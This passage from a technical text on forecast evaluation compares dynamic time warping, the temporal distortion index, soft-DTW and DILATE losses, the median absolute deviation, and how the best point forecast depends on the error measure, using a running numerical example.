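A plain sum also grows with the horizon, so a distance over 168 hours is not comparable with one over 24. To correct for this, *BrainDyn* (2026), which forecasts brain activity, divides the sum by the number of cells on the path. The late forecast's path has seven cells, which gives 4/7 = 0.57. The high forecast has several paths that tie for the smallest sum, with seven, eight or nine cells, so its score ranges from 2.44 to 3.14 depending on how the software breaks ties. Dividing by the horizon instead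 gives the same score whichever path the software picks.

Sakoe and Chiba used a third version. They count each diagonal move twice, because it covers a step of both series at once, and then divide the total by the combined length of the two series, which is the same for every path. The scores are 0.50, 1.67 and 2.50 for the late, flat and high forecasts.

The window usually has a larger effect than any other setting. It limits how far apart in time the path may pair two values. Sakoe and Chiba allowed 108 milliseconds for spoken digits. To see how the window affects forecasts, suppose a fourth forecaster is two steps late and predicts 12, 10, 12, 14, 20, 14.

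| Window | Flat | Late by one step | Late by two steps | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps (no warping) | 14 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| 1 step | 14 | 4 | 22 | 22 |
| Unlimited | 14 | 4 | 8 | 22 |

With no window, a forecast delayed by two steps still scores much better than the flat forecast. With a window of one step, a one-step delay still adds almost nothing to the distance, while a two-step delay adds almost as much as it would without warping. The window should therefore match the delay that the application can tolerate. A window of three steps means 45 minutes for quarter-hourly data and three months for monthly data. A window also saves time, since at a horizon of 720 steps, a window of 10 leaves about 15,000 cells to fill in.

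### Scale and normalization

Multiplying the actual values and the forecasts by 100 multiplies every cell of the table by 100. The path stays the same, and the three distances become 400, 1,400 and 2,200. (With squared differences and no square root, they would grow ten thousandfold.) So DTW is not scale-free, and averaging it over series in different units has the same problem as averaging the MAE.

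The common remedy in pattern matching is to normalize each series separately, by subtracting its own mean and dividing by its own standard deviation. In forecasting, this removes errors that usually matter, such as being 4 units too high throughout. The high forecast's distance falls to zero because it matches the actual series once each has its mean subtracted. A forecast whose rises and falls were all ten times too large would also have a distance of zero. The late forecast scores 1.27, and the flat forecast gets no score because its standard deviation is zero. Separate normalization suits questions about shape alone, such as whether two heartbeats look alike.

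Dividing both series by the same number preserves errors in level and amplitude. The scale used for the MASE works well, although I know of no standard name for the result. In the example, that scale is 2. Dividing the distances by the scale and by the six steps gives 0.33 for the late forecast, 1.17 for the flat one and 1.83 for the high one. The flat forecast's score equals its MASE because warping did not reduce its total error.

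Samara and colleagues instead use a ratio, the sequence similarity factor, which divides the forecast's DTW distance by that of a constant forecast equal to the mean of the observed values. *An inner boundary condition for solar wind models based on coronal density* (2022) uses the same factor and treats a value above 1 as worse than the constant. In the example, the constant's distance is 14, so the late forecast scores 0.29, the flat one exactly 1 and the high one 1.57. The constant is harder to beat than a naive forecast because it uses the mean of the test period, which nobody knows in advance. The factor is undefined if the observed values never change, because the constant's distance is then zero.

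Some benchmarks instead rescale the data before scoring. *BITS* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for series with missing or unevenly spaced values, by default maps the data to a common range using its minimum and maximum. It computes DTW as a plain sum, with no window and no division by length.

### What the stretching forgives

Suppose electricity demand over seven hours is 10, 10, 10, 20, 10, 10, 10. A forecast of 10, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 10 has a DTW distance of zero, because the path pairs the single actual 20 with all five forecast 20s and the remaining 10s with each other. A utility that believed the forecast would pay for five hours of extra capacity but need only one. The distance is also zero for a forecast with a single 20 in the second or sixth hour.

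Researchers who use DTW call a value matched to many others a singularity. In the running example, the paths with the smallest total for the high forecast can pair the actual peak of 20 with the forecast values 18, 24 and 18, which is how the total falls by 2. Samara and colleagues list the usual countermeasures, which are a window, a penalty on sideways moves, or a rule that each sideways move must be accompanied by a diagonal one. A window limits the size of a singularity but doesn't prevent it. Samara and colleagues still allow singularities in their own work, because similar but not identical series can't be aligned well without them.

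*Application and development of advanced mathematical tools for population and time series* (2025), on pulsars, notes that a DTW distance of zero does not mean that two series are equal, and that DTW does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. The demand example breaks this rule, because the one-hour peak is 10 away from a flat line at 10 and 0 away from the five-hour peak, but the five-hour peak is 50 away from the flat line. Two forecasts can therefore both be close to the same reference series and still be far from each other.

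DTW is useful when shape matters more than exact timing, as in forecasts of the solar wind. Streams of fast particles from the Sun reach the Earth every few weeks, and the physical model EUHFORIA tends to predict their arrival too early or too late. Sometimes it is unclear which predicted stream corresponds to which observed one. Samara and colleagues compared predicted and measured wind speeds over nearly two years and used DTW because it matches the whole record without requiring events to be defined first. The path also gives the time and speed difference for each matched pair, which a single error score would not.

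Laperre, Amaya and Lapenta (2020), in *Dynamic Time Warping as a New Evaluation for Dst Forecast*, trained a neural network to predict the Dst index, which measures disturbances of the Earth's magnetic field, one to six hours ahead. Its RMSE and its correlation with the observations were comparable to the best published results, but plots showed that it mostly repeated the last known value and so predicted storms late. Laperre and colleagues then built a measure based on DTW that detects this kind of shift. In the table above, the shift appears as the run of cells one column to the right of the diagonal. Because a late copy of the observations can also have a low DTW distance, the path is the more useful output here.

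The hour usually matters for power demand. A battery discharged at five o'clock does not reduce a peak at seven, and a flood warning that arrives after the water is useless, however accurately it describes the flood wave. DTW with a wide window is the wrong measure for such uses, and several fields have developed other measures.

### Scoring timing directly

Step-by-step measures count a displaced peak as two misses, which forecasters of household electricity call the double penalty. The late forecast's errors of −6 and 6 are an example. *Review of Low Voltage Load Forecasting* (2021) describes how this penalty can make a flat forecast score better than a better-informed one. Models trained to minimize such errors tend to produce flat curves when the time of a peak is uncertain.

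The adjusted p-norm error, which Stephen Haben and colleagues proposed in 2014, is a compromise between point-by-point error and dynamic time warping. It lets forecast values swap places within a narrow window and keeps the arrangement with the smallest error, raising errors to the fourth power to emphasize peaks. Each forecast value is used once, so a five-hour peak can't be matched to a one-hour peak without error. In the running example, the late forecast scores 7.18 and the flat one 7.06 without swapping. If values may move by one step, exchanging the late forecast's 14 and 20 lowers its score to 2.83, while the flat forecast stays at 7.06 and the high one at 6.26. *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Short-Term Household Electricity Load Forecasting* (2024) uses this measure with a one-hour window for hourly data, whereas Haben and colleagues allowed three half-hours.

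Another approach is to score the peak separately. *Electricity Load and Peak Forecasting* (2023) reports on a competition that scored forecasts of the daily peak on magnitude, timing and shape. Magnitude was the percentage error in the peak's height. Timing was the number of hours between the forecast peak and the actual one, so forecasting 8 pm for a 6 pm peak gave an error of 2. The final round gave different timing errors different weights. The shape score compared the forecast and actual curves over the five hours around the actual peak, after dividing each curve by its own highest value.

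Flood forecasters do much the same. *A Hybrid Machine Learning Framework for Improved Short-Term Peak-Flow Forecasting* (2026) subtracts the observed time of the crest from the forecast time, in steps of six hours, so a positive number means a late forecast. *Rainfall-Runoff Prediction at Multiple Timescales with a Single Long Short-Term Memory Network* (2020) finds the highest forecast value within a day of each important observed peak and averages the time differences. Even a nearly flat forecast has a highest value in that window, so a forecast can miss the flood altogether and still have a small timing error.

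Matching whole events avoids this. *PeakFocus* (2026), on electricity load, pairs forecast and actual peaks within a set tolerance, counts unpaired peaks as false alarms or misses, and measures height error only for the pairs. *Multi-Source Dynamic Graph Learning for Compound-Flood Forecasting in Managed Coastal Systems* (2026) reports the error in the start, height and duration of each matched high-water episode. It also reports a score for missed and false episodes, because small errors may reflect only the few episodes that the model caught.

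### The temporal distortion index

The temporal distortion index (TDI) supplements the DTW distance with a measure of how far the DTW path is from the diagonal. Laura Frías-Paredes and colleagues introduced it in 2016 for energy forecasts. According to *Benchmarking of Deep Learning Irradiance Forecasting Models from Sky Images* (2021), it is the area between the path and the diagonal, as a share of the total area on one side of the diagonal. The late forecast's path encloses 4.5 of 12.5 units of area, so its TDI is 36%. A 2017 refinement splits the area into one part for early forecasts and another for late ones.

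The TDI is easy to misread on its own. The flat forecast has no peak, but its TDI is zero because its optimal path is the diagonal. The high forecast is on time at every step, but its TDI is above zero because leaving the diagonal lowers the path's total cost by 2. A low TDI is evidence of good timing only when the DTW distance is also low. A bias in level can also look like a timing error, but removing the bias before computing the path would solve this.

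### Soft-DTW and the DILATE loss

If DTW describes what users want, forecasting networks could be trained to minimize it. Training adjusts a network in small steps, and each step uses the slope of the error with respect to the forecast. DTW has no well-defined slope where two alignment paths tie for the smallest total distance, because a tiny change in the forecast can switch the path.

Cuturi and Blondel (2017), in *Soft-DTW*, smoothed this out by replacing the minimum with a soft minimum,

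$$\mathrm{softmin}_\gamma(a_1,\dots,a_n) = -\gamma \log \sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{-a_k/\gamma} ,$$

in which every path contributes and cheap paths contribute most. In the last cell of the table above, the three preceding costs are 4, 2 and 8. Their minimum is 2, and their soft minimum is 1.87 with $\gamma = 1$ and 2.00 with $\gamma = 0.1$. As $\gamma$ shrinks, soft-DTW becomes ordinary DTW.

*Differentiable Divergences Between Time Series* (2020) analyzes two problems caused by the smoothing. For two identical series, the best path has a total difference of zero, but all the other paths also contribute and push the soft minimum below zero. With squared differences, the series closest to a given one is also never that series itself, so a perfect forecast does not get the best score. The correction subtracts half of each series' soft-DTW with itself from the soft-DTW between the two. *Soft-MSM* (2026)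 notes that the corrected version is never negative and is zero when the two series are equal.

Le Guen and Thome (2019), in *Shape and Time Distortion Loss for Training Deep Time Series Forecasting Models*, were interested in sudden changes, such as a sharp drop in solar power. Training on soft-DTW gave sharp forecasts, but nothing kept the drops at the right time. Their loss, called DILATE, adds a timing penalty:

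$$\mathrm{DILATE} = \alpha \cdot \text{soft-DTW} + (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{smoothed TDI} .$$

Their TDI sums the squared distance of each path cell from the diagonal and divides by the square of the horizon. For the late forecast, this gives 5/36 ≈ 0.14. The penalty can also be larger for late forecasts than for early ones.

They compared three training losses, each with two small networks, on three datasets: artificial series with a sudden step, electrocardiograms, and hourly road occupancy in California. They repeated every experiment ten times. The table shows the results for the recurrent network, which did better than the other network in most comparisons. The MSE and DTW figures are multiplied by 100 and the TDI figures by 10.

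| Data | Trained on | MSE | DTW | TDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial steps | MSE | 1.10 | 24.6 | 17.2 |
| | Soft-DTW | 2.31 | 22.7 | 20.0 |
| | DILATE | 1.21 | 23.1 | 14.8 |
| Electrocardiograms | MSE | 21.2 | 17.8 | 8.27 |
| | Soft-DTW | 75.1 | 17.1 | 27.2 |
| | DILATE | 30.3 | 16.1 | 6.59 |
| Road traffic | MSE | 0.89 | 24.6 | 15.4 |
| | Soft-DTW | 2.22 | 22.6 | 22.3 |
| | DILATE | 1.00 | 23.0 | 14.4 |

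As the demand example would suggest, soft-DTW improved the DTW distance on the electrocardiograms by 4% but more than tripled the MSE and the TDI. DILATE kept most of the gain in shape and improved the timing. Across both networks, it beat MSE training on DTW and TDI in all six comparisons, significantly in five for DTW and three for TDI. Its MSE was significantly worse in three of the six, and for the simpler network on traffic data, the MSE tripled.

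A network trained on DTW and TDI should do well on them, so two measures not used in training gave a more informative test. On the first, which compares the slopes of the two curves, DILATE beat MSE training on all three datasets. On the second, which measures how far apart in time the sudden changes lie, DILATE's advantage was between 1% and 6%, mostly well within the variation between runs.

Le Guen and Thome also tried putting the timing constraint inside the path search, as a window does. On the artificial steps, the windowed version had a slightly better DTW distance than DILATE (21.6 against 23.1), but a worse TDI (19.6 against 14.8) and a higher MSE. They recommend computing the unconstrained path first and then penalizing its departures from the diagonal. When they reduced the weight on shape towards zero, the MSE and the shape error both rose sharply. A timing penalty alone does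 not constrain the forecast's shape, which is also why the flat forecast has a perfect TDI.

The survey *Deep Time-Series Forecasting in 10 Years* (2026) mentions later variants that limit path length to rule out spurious alignments, or that prefer to match steps whose neighbours also look alike. Papers disagree on whether DTW-based losses help ordinary forecasting. *DistDF* (2025) found that soft-DTW improved little on MSE training. With one of its two test networks, soft-DTW was better on an electricity dataset and worse on the others. *Multivariate Time Series Forecasting needs Cross Variable Loss* (2026) reports that soft-DTW does improve on MSE, on average over four datasets. Both papers promote a rival loss and score the forecasts by MSE and MAE, so neither shows whether soft-DTW produces forecasts with better shapes. *Deep Time-series Forecasting Needs Kernelized Moment Balancing*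 (2026) objects on theoretical grounds that no one has shown these shape losses to be unbiased when neighbouring values are correlated, as they nearly always are.

### DTW as a score in recent work

Using DTW to judge finished forecasts has become fairly common. *Can Time-Series Foundation Models Perform Building Energy Management Tasks?* (2025) reports it beside the RMSE and a peak recall rate, on the grounds that a model may get the trend right but the pace wrong. *STaT* (2026) reports DTW and the TDI beside MSE and MAE. Yan and colleagues use two plots of climate forecasts to illustrate the usual reason for reporting DTW as well as pointwise error. In one, Warpformer has the lower MSE, while NeuralFlows has the lower DTW distance and follows the rises and falls better. They picked these cases as illustrations, so the plots show that the two measures can disagree, but not how often.

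Weerasekara and Wickramanayake (2026), in *TopoCast*, think DTW is insufficient. They use a technique from topology to turn a repeating signal into loops, then check whether the strongest loop in the forecast covers the same time steps as the strongest loop in the actual data. In a test with an artificial heartbeat, a forecast shifted by half a beat scored zero for this overlap. The shifted forecast's MSE was 0.032, about three times that of a smoothed forecast with no heartbeats.

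Their results on real data support DTW less than they seem to have intended. They publish the full set of measures for five neural networks on two datasets, weekly flu cases and daily exchange rates, and on both the DTW distance ranks the networks in exactly the same order as the MSE. The TDI ranks them differently. On exchange rates, they cite FEDformer's TDI of 52.1, the highest of the five, as evidence of large shifts in time that other measures miss. But three of the other networks score between 46.9 and 49.8, and the lowest value, 28.9, belongs to Informer, whose MSE is about sixteen times that of the best network. Exchange rates have few real peaks to line up, so the DTW paths probably leave the diagonal for reasons unrelated to timing.

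## Using the median absolute deviation

The median absolute deviation measures how far a forecast's errors lie from their median. It describes the spread of the errors, not their size, so a forecast that misses by the same amount at every step gets a perfect score. The usual abbreviation, MAD, is ambiguous because people also use it for two other quantities.

### Three quantities called MAD

Let $e_t$ be the errors of a forecast over $n$ steps, $\bar e$ their mean and $\tilde e$ their median. "MAD" can refer to any of these:

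$$\text{mean absolute error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}|e_t|$$

$$\text{mean absolute deviation around the mean} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}|e_t - \bar e|$$

$$\text{median absolute deviation} = \operatorname{median}_t\,|e_t - \tilde e|$$

In business forecasting, MAD usually means the mean absolute error. *Error measures* treats the two names as interchangeable, and Oracle's *Mean Absolute Deviation*, a help page for planning software, defines MAD the same way. Statistical software uses the other two meanings. In pandas, a Python library for data analysis, the function `mad()`, deprecated in version 1.5.0, returned the mean absolute deviation. In the statistics language R, `mad()` returns the median absolute deviation multiplied by 1.4826. For the errors of the flat forecast in the running example, pandas gives 2.33 and R gives 1.48. Even a printed formula doesn't always show which measure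 a paper used. *SPINEX-TimeSeries* (2024), a benchmark of forecasting methods, prints the formula for the mean absolute error under the name MAD but reports values that don't seem to fit it.

To check whether a program computes the mean absolute error or one of the two deviations, we can add a constant more than twice the largest error to every forecast and run the program again. Only the mean absolute error will change, because the center of each deviation moves with the errors. A smaller constant might not change it. For example, adding 0.5 to the flat forecast increases three of its errors by 0.5 and reduces the other three by 0.5, so the mean absolute error stays at 2.33.

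A single large error shows how the two deviations differ. If the flat forecast's error of 7 were 700, the mean absolute deviation would rise from 2.33 to 194.6, while the median absolute deviation would stay at 1. From here on, MAD means the median absolute deviation.

### Spread without bias

To compute the MAD of the flat forecast, we first sort its errors, which gives −3, −1, −1, 1, 1, 7. The median of these six values is halfway between the third and the fourth, so it is 0. The sorted distances from 0 are 1, 1, 1, 1, 3 and 7, and their median, the MAD, is 1.

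The median absolute error omits the first step and is the median distance of the errors from zero. The table shows both measures beside the ones based on means.

| | Flat | Late | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 2.33 | 3.33 | 4.00 |
| Mean absolute deviation around the mean | 2.33 | 3.33 | 0 |
| Median absolute error | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Median absolute deviation | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Mean error | 0.67 | 0 | −4 |
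| Median error | 0 | 0 | −4 |

The high forecast's errors are all the same, so its MAD is 0, the best possible score. Oracle's help page says the method with the smallest MAD is the most reliable. That is reasonable if MAD means the mean absolute error, but someone who applied it to the median absolute deviation would choose the forecast with the largest mean absolute error of the three.

The level of a constant forecast does not affect its MAD. The naive forecast of 10 for all six steps has a MAD of 1, the same as the flat forecast of 13, and so would a forecast of 1,000. In each case the errors are the actual values shifted by a constant, so their MAD equals that of the actual values. All of these forecasts score better than the late forecast, which has a MAD of 2.

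The median absolute error and the MAD are equal for the flat and late forecasts because both forecasts have a median error of 0. In general, the two measures differ by at most the absolute value of the median error, so a large gap between them always indicates bias.

### How many bad errors it can withstand

The MAD comes from robust statistics, the study of methods that a few outliers cannot make unreliable. Carl Friedrich Gauss described the idea in 1816, and Frank Hampel brought it into modern robust statistics in a 1974 paper.

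Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, illustrate the usefulness of the median absolute deviation (MAD) with five measurements of a length: 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31 and 6.28. If a misplaced decimal point turns the fourth into 63.1, the standard deviation rises from 0.035 to 25.41, but the MAD does not change.

The breakdown point, or breakdown value, measures this resistance. It is the smallest share of the data that one has to replace with arbitrary values to move the result arbitrarily far. A single value is enough for the mean and the standard deviation, so their breakdown point is $1/n$, which approaches zero as the data grow. For the median and the MAD it is about one half, the highest possible for any sensible measure of center or spread, because beyond that point the bad values are the majority. In the flat forecast, the errors of 7 and −3 could both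 be in the millions and the MAD would still be 1, but a third error of that size would make the MAD huge too.

A single bad value can still change a resistant measure. The guide to the yohou library states that one catastrophic forecast does not affect the median absolute error, but this is true only if the error was already above the median. If one of the flat forecast's errors of 1 became 1,000, the sorted sizes would be 1, 1, 1, 3, 7 and 1,000, and the median absolute error would double from 1 to 2. Making that one error even larger would not raise the median any further.

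### The factor 1.4826

For normally distributed errors, half the values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the center. The MAD is therefore 0.6745 times the standard deviation, and multiplying it by 1/0.6745 = 1.4826 gives an estimate of the standard deviation. In the course slides *Robust Statistics*, Rousseeuw (2019) calls the result the normalized version and warns readers to check whether their software includes such a factor.

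The corresponding factor for converting the mean absolute error to a standard deviation is 1.25, provided that the errors are normal and the forecast is unbiased. Confusing the two measures' abbreviations can lead to the wrong safety stock, because planners often set it as a multiple of the standard deviation. A planner who multiplies a mean absolute error by 1.4826 gets a standard deviation that is 18% too high, and one who multiplies a median absolute deviation by 1.25 gets one that is 16% too low.

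The factor also depends on the shape of the distribution. *Automatic Anomaly Detection in the Cloud Via Statistical Learning* (2017) gives a general rule: divide 1 by the 0.75 quantile of the assumed distribution, the value that three quarters of the data lie below. The rule assumes a symmetric distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Forecast errors often have more extreme values than a normal distribution. If they follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the right factor is 2.04, and using 1.4826 understates the standard deviation by 27%.

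Small samples also need a larger factor. Chandra and Gorelik (2010) estimated it by simulating normal samples of 2 to 80 values, and found that it falls toward 1.4826 as the sample grows. The running example has only six errors, which is too few for a reliable estimate with any factor.

### What robustness costs

The MAD uses the data less efficiently than the standard deviation. Rousseeuw's slides give its efficiency for normal data as 37%, so the MAD of 100 errors is about as precise as the standard deviation of 37. In 1993 Rousseeuw and Christophe Croux proposed alternatives with the same breakdown point. One of them, called $Q_n$, takes roughly the first quartile of the distances between all pairs of values and multiplies it by 2.219. It doesn't require an estimate of the center and has an efficiency of 82%.

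A more serious problem for forecasters is that the MAD can stay low even when almost half of the errors are huge. Suppose a utility forecasts the demand for each hour of a day. In 13 quiet hours, demand is 1 megawatt above the forecast seven times and 1 megawatt below it six times. In the other 11 hours, when people are awake and cooking, demand is 50 megawatts above the forecast. The median absolute error is 1 and the MAD is 2, but the mean absolute error is 23.5. In robust statistics the outliers are usually contamination, such as a misplaced decimal point, but here they occur in the hours that matter most to the utility.

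The opposite failure, which Rousseeuw calls implosion, happens when the measure shrinks to zero. If more than half of the errors are identical, their shared value is the median, so most deviations from it are zero and the MAD is zero, whatever the other errors are. This is common with intermittent series. Suppose a spare part sells 50 units in each of four months of the year and none in the other eight. A forecast of zero for every month has a MAD of 0 and a median absolute error of 0, although it missed all 200 units.

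### What to report beside it

The MAD should be reported with at least one measure of bias, and the median error is the natural choice. If the errors are roughly symmetric, about half of them lie within one MAD of the median error. The high forecast has a median error of −4 and a MAD of 0, so its user can correct it by subtracting 4. The late forecast has a median error of 0 and a MAD of 2, so it has no such simple correction.

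However, the median error, like the MAD, is barely affected by occasional large misses. In the utility's forecast it is only 1 megawatt, so the pair would look excellent, but the mean error is 23 megawatts. I would therefore report the mean error as well, particularly when large misses are costly.

*Error measures* describes a tracking signal for deciding whether a bias is large enough to matter. The signal is the running sum of the errors divided by the mean absolute error, and a common rule of thumb treats a forecast as biased if the signal stays outside the range from −4 to 4. In the running example, the signal after six steps is 4/2.33 = 1.7 for the flat forecast, 0 for the late one and −24/4 = −6 for the high one. When every error is the same, the signal's magnitude equals the number of steps, so it would leave the range at the fifth step.

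### Where it is useful

The MAD suits a forecaster who plans to correct the bias and wants to know how much error would remain. The correction has to come from earlier forecast origins, because the forecaster doesn't yet know the median error of the test period. The high forecast would become perfect if its bias had been the same at those origins. If the bias changes from month to month, the MAD within each month understates the error that would remain after correction.

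The MAD is also useful for putting a series on a common scale when its history contains extreme values. One subtracts the median and divides by the MAD, instead of using the mean and the standard deviation. The training values of the running example are 8, 10, 8, 10, 12 and 10, with a standard deviation of 1.51 and a MAD of 1, or 1.48 after multiplying by 1.4826. If a clerk had typed 120 instead of 12, the standard deviation would be 45 and the scale of the MASE would rise from 2 to 45.2, but the MAD would still be 1.

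Dividing by the MAD works badly for a series with a trend. The values 1 to 100 in order have a MAD of 25, although the series rises by only 1 per step. The MAD of the changes between steps, or of what remains after removing the trend, measures the noise instead. If more than half of the values are equal, the MAD is zero and the division fails.

A third use is spotting anomalous errors. The usual rule flags an error that lies more than 2.5 or 3 standard deviations from the mean. *Detecting outliers* (Leys, Ley and Klein, 2013) found that researchers still commonly used this rule and recommended the MAD instead. The usual rule can miss an outlier because the outlier inflates the standard deviation used to judge it. Among $n$ values, none can lie more than $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations from the mean. For the five lengths that limit is 1.79, and the value with the misplaced decimal point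 lies 1.79 standard deviations from the mean. With a cutoff of 3, the rule cannot flag anything in a sample of ten or fewer.

The robust score subtracts the median and divides by 1.4826 times the MAD. The mistyped length scores 1,277.5, well above a cutoff of 2.5. In the running example, the flat forecast's miss at the peak scores 7/1.4826 = 4.7, compared with an ordinary score of 1.8. The late forecast's two misses of 6 score only 2.0 each because its typical error is larger.

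That flagged error occurs at the peak of the series, so deleting it would remove the one step where the flat forecast fails badly. Rousseeuw and Hubert treat a flag as a reason to investigate, since an outlier may be a correct observation made under unusual circumstances. The cutoff also produces false alarms. About 1.2% of normal errors lie beyond 2.5 standard deviations, but the same robust rule flags about 7.7% of Laplace errors. Anyone who plans to exclude flagged errors from a comparison should choose the rule before seeing any scores. *How to Classify, Detect, and Manage Univariate and Multivariate Outliers* (2019), a later paper by Leys and others, recommends registering such decisions in advance so that researchers can't adjust them to suit the result.

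### The median of scaled errors

Like the MAE, the MAD is in the units of the data, so it needs scaling before averaging across series. Dividing it by the scale of the MASE, which is 2 in the running example, gives 0.5 for the flat forecast, 1 for the late one and 0 for the high one.

These numbers still leave out bias. A better robust measure of accuracy is the median absolute scaled error (MdASE), which scales the errors themselves and takes the median of their absolute values. It is 0.5 for the flat forecast, 1 for the late one and 2 for the high one.

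Forecasters used medians in this way before scaled errors existed. Armstrong and Collopy recommended the median absolute percentage error in 1992, as did Robert Fildes. A median can be calculated when a few percentage errors are infinite, since they count as the largest values, but not when some are undefined, which happens when the error and the actual value are both zero. Scaled errors avoid both problems unless the scale is zero.

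With many series, one can pool all the scaled errors and take a single median. In the Danish electricity data, for instance, the hydro series would supply only one forty-seventh of the errors and would hardly move the median. But the pooled median would also hardly change if a method failed completely on a small share of a retailer's products, and the method could fail on even 40% of them without making the score look alarming.

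Software may also scale by the median size of the naive errors instead of their mean. The documentation of aeon's *median_absolute_scaled_error* has an example with the training values 5, 0.5, 4, 6, 3, 5 and 2. The changes between them have a mean and median size of 3, so both definitions give the same score. The choice can matter a lot on other data. For the spare part that sells 5 units in every month except one, the mean change is tiny, which makes the scores very large, and the median change is zero, so no score can be calculated.

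## Which forecast each measure makes best

In the running example, no forecast comes first on all four measures, and each of the three comes first on at least one.

| Measure | Flat | Late | High | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute scaled error | 1.17 | 1.67 | 2.00 | Flat |
| Directional accuracy (path direction) | 0% | 80% | 100% | High |
| DTW distance | 14 | 4 | 22 | Late |
| Median absolute deviation | 1 | 2 | 0 | High |

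Higher is better for directional accuracy, and lower is better for the other measures. Nobody tuned these forecasts to a measure. A forecaster who knows the measure in advance can tune a forecast to it, and the best forecast then changes with the measure even if the forecaster's beliefs about the future don't.

### One distribution, several best numbers

Suppose a forecaster knows exactly how likely each level of tomorrow's sales is but has to state a single number. Kolassa (2020), in *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*, argued that the right number depends on the measure. For squared error it is the mean. If the outcomes $Y$ have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error of a forecast $x$ is

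$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Y-x)^2\right] = \sigma^2 + (\mu - x)^2 .$$

The forecaster cannot change the variance, and the second term is zero when $x = \mu$.

The median is the forecast with the lowest expected absolute error. Raising a forecast slightly increases the error for every outcome below it and reduces the error by the same amount for every outcome above it. Raising it therefore lowers the expected error as long as more than half the probability lies above the forecast, and the same reasoning applies to lowering it. The MASE divides the MAE by a scale fixed beforehand, so its best forecast is also the median. The flat forecast of 13 is the median of the six actual values, and no constant has a lower MAE. The constant with the lowest MSE is their mean, 13.67.

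When the distribution is symmetric, the mean and the median coincide, so the same forecast is best for squared and absolute error. Sales distributions are rarely symmetric. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?*, a 2022 commentary, uses a skewed distribution with a mean of 2, for which the best forecast is 2 for squared error, 1.68 for absolute error and 0.69 for the MAPE. It also considers a retailer whose product forecasts must add up to the forecast for the total. For two independent products with this distribution, the medians add up to 3.36, but the median of the total is 3.67. The forecasts that minimize the MAPE add up to 1.39, but the best forecast for the total is 2.67. Only the means are sure to add up, so the MASE, which is based on absolute error, is a poor choice for scoring forecasts that must add up.

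Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, showed that a mismatch between the forecast and the error measure can badly distort a comparison. In a simulation of a volatile asset value over 100,000 days, a "statistician" knew the process and always stated the true mean, an "optimist" always stated 5, and a "pessimist" always stated 0.05. The statistician had by far the lowest squared error, but the pessimist had the lowest MAE, 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97, and a percentage error about 18 times smaller than the statistician's. With the same knowledge, the statistician would have reached an MAE of 0.86 by stating the median, which is 0.455 times the mean here.

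Gneiting concludes that whoever requests a forecast should either announce the measure or name the number wanted, such as the mean, and then use a measure that fits it. Common practice is looser. Of the 32 papers in the 2008 volume of the International Journal of Forecasting that averaged forecast errors, 21 used squared errors, 10 absolute errors and 8 percentage errors, so some must have applied several measures to the same forecasts. Kolassa also objects to this in a 2020 commentary, because one number cannot be the best forecast under all of them. *Error measures* still recommends looking at several measures. The two positions are compatible if the extra measures are used to diagnose a forecast, as in the table above, and not to rank forecasters who were aiming for a different number.

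*What Is the Best Point Forecast?* (Rostami-Tabar, 2026) extends the argument to training. A model trained on squared errors learns the mean and one trained on absolute errors learns the median, so training a model on one and testing it on the other penalizes it for doing what it was trained to do. This may be why TimesFM-3 beat the classical methods on MASE but lost to them on RMSSE when the series had many zeros. That pattern would appear if TimesFM-3's forecasts were close to the median and the classical methods' forecasts were close to the mean.

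Several measures can match the same target, and the choice among them can change which forecast ranks higher. Many measures besides squared error have the mean as their best forecast, and *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) cites Andrew Patton's result that these measures can rank two imperfect forecasts differently, even with unlimited data.

### What direction and spread leave open

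When directional accuracy is measured from the forecast origin, any forecast on the more likely side of the last known value is best. If that value is 10 and a rise has a 60% chance, forecasts of 10.01 and 1,000 are equally good. Ties aside, the median lies on the more likely side, so a forecaster who aims for a good MASE loses no directional accuracy. The mean may lie on the other side. If a price has a 90% chance of falling by 1 and a 10% chance of rising by 20, the mean change is +1.1. The best forecast for squared error is therefore a rise, which gets the direction wrong 90% of the time, although a trader who bought on that forecast would still make money on average.

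Path direction determines even less about the best forecast, since it depends only on whether the forecast rises or falls at each step. The MAD does not determine the forecast's level at all, because adding a constant to every forecast leaves the MAD unchanged.

### A spike at an uncertain time

The DTW distance depends on the whole curve, so we cannot find the best forecast one step at a time. Suppose a series of five steps is 0 everywhere except for one spike of height 10, which falls at step 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. The forecaster knows all this but not where the spike will fall. The table compares three forecasts by their average scores over the three possible outcomes.

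| Forecast | MSE | MAE | DTW distance | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hump: 0, 3.33, 3.33, 3.33, 0 | 13.3 | 2.67 | 13.3 | 3.33 |
| Zero: 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 20.0 | 2.00 | 10 | 0 |
| Spike: 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 | 26.7 | 2.67 | 0 | 0 |

At each of the three middle steps, the value is 10 with probability one third and 0 otherwise. The mean is 3.33 and the median is 0, so the hump has the lowest expected squared error and the zero forecast has the lowest expected absolute error. The spike has the lowest DTW distance, which is 0 whichever step the real spike falls on, because the path can stretch the zeros on either side. A forecast spike at step 2 or step 4 would also have a distance of 0.

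If ties count as misses, a fourth forecast scores best on directional accuracy. It is a tent such as 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, which gets 1.33 of the 4 changes right on average, twice as many as the hump or the spike. A tent with a peak of 2,000 would score the same, because only the direction of each change counts.

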